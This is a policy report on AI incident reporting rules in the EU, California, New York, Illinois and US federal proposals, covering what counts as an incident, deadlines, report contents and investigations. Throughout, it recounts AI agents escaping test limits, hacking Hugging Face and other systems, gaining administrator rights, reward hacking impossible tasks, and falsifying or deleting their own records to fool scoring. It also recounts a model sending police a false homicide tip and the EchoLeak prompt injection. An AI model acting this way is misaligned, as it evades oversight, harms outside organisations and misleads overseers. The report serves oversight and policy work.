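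The EU has a separate category, "widespread infringement", that better suits harm spread thinly across many people. Freshfields explains that it covers cross-border breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, people's collective interests. However, the draft guidance that discusses this category concerns high-risk systems and does not address the reporting duty of general-purpose model developers.

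Deliberate misuse is the third case. The AI Incident Database lists a report from November 2025 that a Chinese state-linked operator had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The OECD's definition covers harm from the use of an AI system, regardless of who intended it. The EU's draft guidance for high-risk systems includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a serious cyberattack might also be reportable for a general-purpose model. California would require a report only if the misuse led to harm on the scale its law describes. The espionage case isn't a control incident, because a person directed the agent. Guidance on keeping agents under control can reasonably exclude such cases, but a government that collected only control incidents would miss misuse by criminals and spies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force designing a federal reporting process,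 is also looking at hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

The definitions give these results for the four cases:

| Case | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident | US agencies: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No, according to state officials | Yes |
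| 20 visa applications | Probably not, but perhaps a hazard | Probably not | No | Probably, if "significant" |
| Small losses for two million chatbot users | Yes, if someone traces the losses to the chatbot | Unclear | No | No |
| Espionage with a coding agent | Yes, if it caused harm | Possibly, as a cyberattack | Not without mass harm | No, because a person directed it |

The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), another entry with an AI-written explanation, labels the break-in an incident because it directly harmed property and the company's assets.

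### Whether to include internal events

Besides near misses, GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for covering these incidents is stronger than the case for covering near misses, because some of them harm outsiders. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whether or not the model that broke in was on sale. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and the public learned of this nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked Google for comment.

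Arnold and Llerena expect internal use to become more important. Developers are likely to be the first and most skilled users of their own models. If they use those models to speed up their own research, the gap between what they know and what governments know could grow. A law that applies only to released models would then not cover the most capable ones.

The best argument against covering internal events is that tests are meant to find failures. If researchers ask a model to deceive them and it does, they have learned something useful and nothing has gone wrong. A law should therefore exempt behaviour that a test was designed to bring out, as California's deception clause does, but not behaviour that goes outside the test. For example, the exemption should not cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI had asked them to hack only software inside a closed environment.

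A duty to report could discourage companies from testing their systems. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum testing requirements, so that a company could not avoid reports by skipping tests. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that finding a problem would do them less harm.

### Whether to include near misses

Whether an event is a near miss depends on the definition of an incident. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, they arguably caused a control incident, because they broke a limit the company had set. Under a definition based on harm, the same event was at most a near miss. A law that adopted the federal definition would therefore capture many early warnings without having to mention near misses.

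Near misses are valuable mainly because they are more common than accidents. Hoefer argues that they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure. Enough near misses could also show which safeguards work and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses to detect problems, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

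A duty to report might also improve decisions inside companies. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs before the break-in. If the law had required a report on what its internal team saw in late May, someone would have had to decide whether to file one, and that would probably have brought the matter to more senior staff.

The volume of reports is a serious problem, though. OpenAI found that its agents probed the limits of their test systems more and more often during one training run. If an agent attempts a million tasks in training and tries to get round a restriction in one out of a thousand, that single run produces 1,000 possible near misses, most of which a safeguard would have stopped. An agency that received each one separately would struggle to find the few that mattered.

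The wording makes this worse, because since July 2026 almost any attempt by an agent to reach the internet carries a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of something more serious. One honest company might report five near misses in a year and another 5,000, even if their agents behaved the same way. The difference would only show the agency how each company's lawyers interpret the wording. The federal agencies seem aware of the difficulty, as they leave a common severity scale to future work.

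A better rule would replace "nearly" with facts that an engineer can check. A company would report individually if an agent did any of the following without permission:

- gained access to a network that its operator had closed to it
- obtained administrator rights
- acted on a system belonging to somebody else

Failed attempts would go into a periodic count. Under this rule, OpenAI's agents would have triggered a report in May, when they reached the internet, and again when they gained administrator control of an internal server. Anthropic's visa applications would also have been reportable once the company noticed them.

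This rule fits Arnold and Llerena's view that a law can cover more events if reports are brief, with longer disclosures only for the worst events. They also favour periodic reports for much of the rest. A fixed list would miss some new kinds of failure, so an agency would need the power to revise it, as Arnold and Llerena also recommend.

The list also fixes a weakness in the federal definition, which treats a control incident as a breach of limits that the operator set. Under that definition, a careless developer that set few limits could have fewer incidents than a careful one. The agencies partly address this by including implicit limits, but those are easy to dispute. Acting on another organisation's system without permission should be reportable even if the developer allowed it.

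In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This request makes it harder for other developers to argue that any broader duty would be unworkable, but it does not settle whether near misses should be reportable, because a company can support a stronger law and still want a narrow reporting trigger. After the wiki incident, OpenAI also said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework.

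### How to count repeated failures

Among the counting questions that Sidhu and colleagues list, and that no definition has yet resolved, is whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications over about three months, apparently because of the same fault, and an agency could reasonably record one incident or 20. The AI Incident Database groups events broadly. For example, it files unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during British government tests under one number, 1633. This helps readers who want to find a story, but a regulator would need a separate report from each company.

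Whether related injuries count as one incident or several can determine if they are reportable. Suppose ten companies build health apps on the same model, and a fault in the model seriously injures six users of each app. Together, the 60 injuries meet California's threshold of more than 50 serious injuries, but if each app's injuries count as a separate incident, none of the ten does. Only the model's developer is likely to see that the cases have a common cause, and it may not see this unless the app makers tell it about the injuries.

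A sensible system would have developers file one report for each underlying fault, stating how many times it occurred, how many people it affected and which products it reached. Thresholds for harm would apply to the total across all products. The EU already allows companies to group similar incidents in one report, according to act legal.

A failure that returns after the developer has tried to fix it should count as a new incident. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had used to exchange messages and reach the internet. By 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face, the agents were doing both again. If OpenAI had added this to an earlier report as a repeat, an agency could have missed that the repair had failed.

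## Who must report, to whom and how fast

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has required reports on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a July 2026 amendment probably delays its effect until December 2027.

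### The American state laws

All three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

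Frontier developers of every size must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Consider a start-up that has completed an enormous training run but has few customers. If thieves stole its model and people died as a result, the start-up would have to tell the state, but the state could not fine it under these laws for failing to report.

The fines are small for the companies that do face them. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and the Illinois text. A first violation would cost a company with revenues of $500 million at most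 0.2% of its revenues. The company would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of SB 53 at Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Developers in New York report to the state's new office, DIGIT, while those in Illinois must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

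Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The section doesn't state that the earlier moment counts, so a company might argue that its time started only when its lawyers finished their analysis. Illinois avoids this argument by starting the 72 hours only from the point of reasonable belief.

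If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. That is sensible in an emergency, but it means the office responsible for AI may find out after the police.

The state offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public. None of the three laws sets a deadline for an office to act on a report.

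Large developers must also send the states summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due even if nothing has gone wrong, which makes them one of the few legal channels for early information about unreleased models, but their value depends on how candidly a company assesses itself.

Each state office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's duty starts on 1 January 2027, New York's starts a year later, and the first Illinois report is due by 1 January 2029. California's first report may contain very little because few events meet the law's definition.

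Under all three laws, the state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. New York would still require a copy of every report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

### The EU's two sets of duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no revenue threshold, and publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

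The Act itself sets no number of days for these models. The voluntary Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

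A developer that has not signed the Code has only the Act's general wording to follow, and could dispute how much delay is "undue".

The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. This power took effect only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to the amended start dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. That was three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

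Article 73 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty partly as an early warning system for national authorities. Companies generally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

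It is hard to say whether this duty has started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

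The amended list of dates makes no exception for Article 73, so the article formally applied from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. The early warning system that the Commission described will therefore start at least 16 months late.

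| Law | Companies that must report | Recipient | Deadline for the first report | Maximum fine for not reporting | Periodic summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
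| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, with the same revenue threshold | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Same as New York | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 |
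| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Developers of such models, which the Act presumes to include those above 10^25 operations | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None required |
| EU, high-risk systems (in practice from 2 December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems, whatever their size or computing power | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | Set by national law | None required |

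### The federal position

No federal statute requires American AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe older laws that apply to some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule will matter more to Anthropic if it completes the share offering it filed for in October 2026. All 50 states also require companies to notify people of certain leaks of their personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the event harms no consumers, exposes no data and does not matter to investors.

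The White House has tried to fill this gap without a statute. In October 2026 it unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). After Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models that month, the task force told developers to report any such incident immediately and repair the damage quickly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design the reporting process.

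The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for control incidents. The practices create channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A company that follows them would therefore report some events that no state requires it to.

No statute backs the task force's demand with a fine, but companies still have a strong reason to comply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the administration's current approach to a licensing system in which models need approval before release. A developer that hid an incident would risk trouble releasing its next model. The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But this arrangement depends on the administration's continued interest, and a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

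Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones:

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan has revised a bill that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would rely on independent organisations to assess models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
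- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside companies. Such evaluators could learn of an incident without waiting for a report. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

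The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, so withholding one report for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million. The *Summary* lists theft of a model's weights and loss of control as incidents without requiring that anyone be hurt, whereas the state laws do require it.

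That version would have stopped states from imposing new incident reporting duties on developers, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Hashim and colleagues write that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Under these proposals, companies could not count on one federal duty replacing several state ones.

A narrower House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary receive reports from developers of designated models. These bills have little time to pass, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and any that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of its sponsors is a Republican.

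### The delays before and after a report

A reporting deadline limits the time between when a company discovers an incident and when it first reports it. It doesn't limit how long the company takes to notice the incident, and it may not limit how long it takes to explain what happened.

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting the incident, which they put at roughly two months. Presumably nothing in the tip showed that an AI model had invented it, so officers could have spent those months investigating an innocent person.

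Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. If a company takes 60 days to detect an incident, it must report to an agency by day 63 under New York's deadline and by day 75 under California's. New York's shorter deadline saves 12 days, but halving the detection time would save 30. Neither state would have required a report on a false tip that led to no deaths or injuries.

The public learned only on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German-language wiki in May. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. Both detection and disclosure were slow. A 72-hour reporting deadline could have removed most of the delay in disclosure if the takeover had been a reportable event.

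Lawmakers could speed up detection by starting the reporting deadline when a company should have known of an incident, even if it did not. This would remove the advantage of leaving logs unread, but regulators and companies would argue in every case about what a careful company would have noticed. A single odd line among millions of log entries can look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

The other way is to require regular checks. For instance, a law could require developers to review each action their agents take on outside systems within seven days of the action. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the Philadelphia police would have heard within ten days if the review had caught the tip. Such checks would be expensive if people had to read every log, but developers already use AI systems to monitor their agents. This rule is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for proof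 that the review happened.

An agency should at least measure the delay. The state laws require a report to give the date of the incident, but not the date the company discovered it. When a report arrives two months after an incident, the agency may not know whether the company discovered the incident late or waited to report it.

Shorter deadlines produce less complete reports. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the event had been reportable under all the rules, the first report would have been due by about 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU's Code of Practice and 4 August in California. A report filed within 72 hours might have missed the four other services the agents had reached, since OpenAI disclosed those only later in July. A 15-day report could have included them, but any other company that needed a warning would have waited longer.

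A system can avoid this choice by requiring a brief warning first and an explanation later, as the Code of Practice does. Its signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The three state laws allow developers to amend their first report when they learn more, but don't require it. A company could therefore meet New York's deadline with a few sentences, find the cause a month later and never tell the state. If New York wants to keep its short deadline, it should add a compulsory second report.

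### Developers and deployers outside the laws

The computing threshold leaves out most companies that build AI systems, so small companies don't need a compliance department. Developers can work out before training whether the law will apply. The threshold also covers the most heavily trained models, which tend to show dangerous abilities first.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the threshold measures the wrong thing for agents. It would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. An agent with access to a company's bank account can do serious damage even if it runs on a modest model. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

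In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. This weakens the assumption that only the largest models need watching, though the demonstration does not show how often criminals use such worms.

Models with public weights create a further problem even when they exceed the threshold. Their developer must report incidents, but it might learn of an incident on somebody else's machine from the news, at the same time as the agency. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover every company between the developer and the user.

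The state laws do not require deployers to report incidents. If a bank's assistant moves customers' money without permission, the bank may see the damage weeks before the model's developer does, but the RAISE Act does not require it to tell DIGIT or the developer. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require deployers to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident, but the Omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027 as well.

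California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models. This is unlikely to produce many reports, since companies gain little by disclosing bad news. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports less burdensome to file, which would help small companies most.

Extending every duty to every company would be a mistake, because DIGIT could hardly supervise hundreds of thousands of agent tools. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would handle well-funded start-ups more practically, by treating a developer as large if it had revenues above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. For everyone else, a short report after a serious event would be enough. An organisation could file one if its agent had entered somebody else's system without permission, whether it had built or bought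 the model.

### Countries without a reporting duty

Most countries have no comparable duty for AI developers. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable reporting arrangements. The worldwide share is probably lower, since smaller and poorer countries tend to have fewer specialised regulators.

China relies largely on its general cybersecurity rules. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other companies within four. These deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones. Operators must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

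The Chinese rules, however, cover damage to networks and data, and the company that runs the affected network must report it. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, that company would have to report the attack even if it didn't know an agent was responsible. The agent's developer might not have to explain how its controls had failed. A false tip to the police would probably fall outside the rules because it doesn't damage a network.

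An American state also has difficulty enforcing its laws against foreign developers. The Illinois act's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, but a Chinese company that only publishes a model's weights may have no office or assets in Illinois, so the attorney general could sue and still collect nothing. The EU has somewhat more leverage over companies that want to sell to its 450 million residents, though it faces the same difficulty with weights that anyone can download for free.

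These gaps affect victims as well as regulators. The EU AI Office received a report on the takeover of the German-language wiki because OpenAI sells its models in Europe. If OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused website in a country without a reporting law, that country's government would have had no right to a report and would have relied on OpenAI or a journalist to tell it.

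## What a report must contain and how an incident is investigated

A first report is useful to an agency if it shows which system is responsible and who is still in danger. Finding the cause usually takes weeks, and by then the company may have deleted the records investigators need. A reporting law therefore needs to specify which records a company must keep as well as what its reports must contain.

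### The fields of a report

Most proposed report forms cover what happened and when, the system and its version, the severity of the harm, the people affected, the circumstances and the suspected cause. They differ mainly in how much information they require at the start.

*AI Incidents* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the components of an incident report, drawing on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues compare this list with the European Commission's template and the OECD's framework. CSET wants detailed technical documentation, and wants companies to state whether the harm can be repaired and how often it occurs. The Commission's template identifies the product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. That suits a medical device better than an AI agent,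 whose behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools.

CSET and the OECD try to capture the cause in detail from the start. The Commission first asks only what went wrong and what likely caused it, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The Commission's approach is more realistic, because a company that has to name a cause on the first day will often be wrong and may then feel bound to defend its answer.

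The Commission's template is weaker on the people affected because it concentrates on users. For example, Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, and the Philadelphia police had not asked an Anthropic model for a tip. The OECD covers a wider range of affected people and organisations.

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues proposed a template for incident reports. Under the template, a company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared number links reports on the same incident. The company also marks dates and totals as known, estimated or unknown. It describes what the system did separately from why it did it, and counts affected users and non-users separately.

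The template also defines the end of an incident as the moment the system works normally again. The Commission does not define the end, so one company could report the date it fixed the system and another the date the harm stopped. In July's break-in, the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July but continued breaking into OpenAI's own machines until 19 July.

The template has two gaps. It has no field for the company's response, and its list of intended uses, which includes medical diagnosis and recruitment, has no entry for training or testing. Both would be easy to add. Sidhu and colleagues would ask for basic facts and rough estimates first and leave detailed technical information for later. With a field for the response, that division looks roughly like this:

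| Field | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Event and timeline | What the system did, when the company noticed, estimated start | Full sequence of events and end date |
| System and version | Model name, exact version, connected tools | Recent changes and other systems involved |
| Severity | Type of harm and rough scale | Final counts, costs and whether the damage can be repaired |
| People affected | Everyone identified so far, including non-users | Others whom the company finds in its logs |
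| Context | The task, and whether it was a test, internal use or public use | Full instructions and the state of each safeguard |
| Suspected cause | Best guess, marked as a guess | Root cause, with the evidence for it |
| Response | Whether the system is still running and whom the company has warned | The repair and proof that it works |

An agency should probably read the last row first, because if the system is still running, other organisations may need a warning before anyone knows the cause.

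### What agents add

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's mistake into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague instruction or a web page with a hidden command. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this last term only to classify behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

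If a bank's AI assistant sent a customer's rent to the wrong account, the bank's ordinary payment record would show the transfer but not what caused it. The developer may have updated the model the day before, the customer may have two landlords with similar names, or the assistant may have misread an account number. Several of these can be true at once, and each needs a different fix.

To tell the causes apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. An activity log contains everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions.

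Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what is lost without these logs. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen. But outsiders could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden text for a real request or had recognised it as hostile and obeyed anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

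An agent's written reasoning is valuable evidence because it may show what the agent was trying to do, but it can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not match how they reached their answers, and other work in which models hid bad reasoning after being trained with penalties for it. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against the agent's actions.

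Full logs are too long and too private to attach to every report. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log, and that the company keep the complete records for investigators who ask. The company would also record changes to the system and be ready to give investigators secure access to the same version of the model so that they can rerun the event.

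The agent's instructions also matter legally, because under the federal definition an action counts towards a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to take it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to give agents instructions that clearly set out the task and its limits. If a company keeps those instructions, an agency can compare them with what the agent did instead of relying on the company's memory of what it meant.

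### Tracing an agent to its operator

When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution, which means tracing an agent's actions to the organisation that runs it. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered attribution after release. NVIDIA's method is to watermark the content its models generate, which would not help a company find out who had broken into its servers.

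A developer could label its agents' internet traffic, as a number plate identifies a car. This would help with agents that behave normally but end up on the wrong website, like the one that filled in real visa forms. It would help less with agents that escape, because they may leave by a route that adds no label. The federal agencies advise routing any network traffic agents need through a monitored gateway, but OpenAI's agents had found an unauthorised way out.

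A more dependable method is to search the developers' own logs. The federal guidance advises companies to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face could have sent the times of the intrusion to every large developer on 16 July and asked each to check its logs. Victims may hesitate to send such details to several companies, one of which may be to blame, so an agency could ask on their behalf. New York's DIGIT will soon have a register of large developers, so it will know whom to ask.

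Agents also need fixed identities inside a company. During the break-in, OpenAI's agents chose their own names when they wrote to one another. The outside investigators thought one of these names, PHASEONE, referred to a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent.

### Keeping the evidence, and the cost to privacy

Companies have to start keeping records before an incident happens. NIST's *Incident response preparation AI systems*, a document on the agency's website, says that evidence not collected by then "does not exist", and that customers of AI systems often lack logs of prompts and answers, a history of model versions and records of agents' decisions.

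The federal guidance includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence as one of its ten practices, but following the guidance is voluntary. In November, NIST still listed evidence collection among its areas for future work. GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a thief or a curious employee could misuse the same logs that help an investigator. Removing names gives only partial protection, since Sidhu and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

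Companies limit the risk by deleting logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. But Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If it had deleted the log after 30 days, nobody could have worked out why the model sent the tip.

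Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and store logs for longer when agents handle money or use people's accounts. This is sensible because an agent's bank transfers carry very different risks from a conversation about a recipe. A law could require longer storage for logs from training and internal tests. These usually contain much less about customers, so the privacy argument for deleting them early is weak. They can still contain private data, such as the data OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face.

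Agents may also interfere with the records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is visible. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, because the systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The outside investigation of July's break-in is the fullest test of these requirements so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August, and published their results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

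OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more material. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

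Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI's account of the agents' motive agrees with their findings but draws partly on their work. They also found that impossible tasks, which the benchmark's creators estimated at 30% to 40% of the total, had led agents to look for ways to cheat.

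The investigation also produced evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, which was an open question under California's deception clause. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had put a lot of work into falsifying or deleting their own records to fool the scoring system. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments. An agency deciding whether the law required a report would have wanted this evidence in July, but finding it took an investigation.

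The records had other gaps. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment each was written. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the timeline and checked it against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to its systems to alter the messages. The investigators thought the agents were unlikely to have changed much but could not rule it out.

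The investigators also could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one played down plainly malicious behaviour. Using another company's model would have reduced this problem, but it would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

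The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant nobody could test whether the agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks. A future rule could require companies to store such a model securely and let investigators run it in isolation.

The agreement with OpenAI imposed the largest limits on the inquiry, confining it to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for using unintended methods. That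 finding may be the most useful lesson for other developers. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but METR and Redwood did not check it.

### Whether serious incidents need an independent investigator

In most countries, someone other than the airline investigates a plane crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to examine, can demand records and publishes what it finds. It cannot fine anyone or write aviation rules. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because a board inside a department may find it hard to criticise that department's work.

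CSET recommends an independent investigative agency for AI, which could uncover facts not apparent when a company files its report. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary inquiries into this year's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

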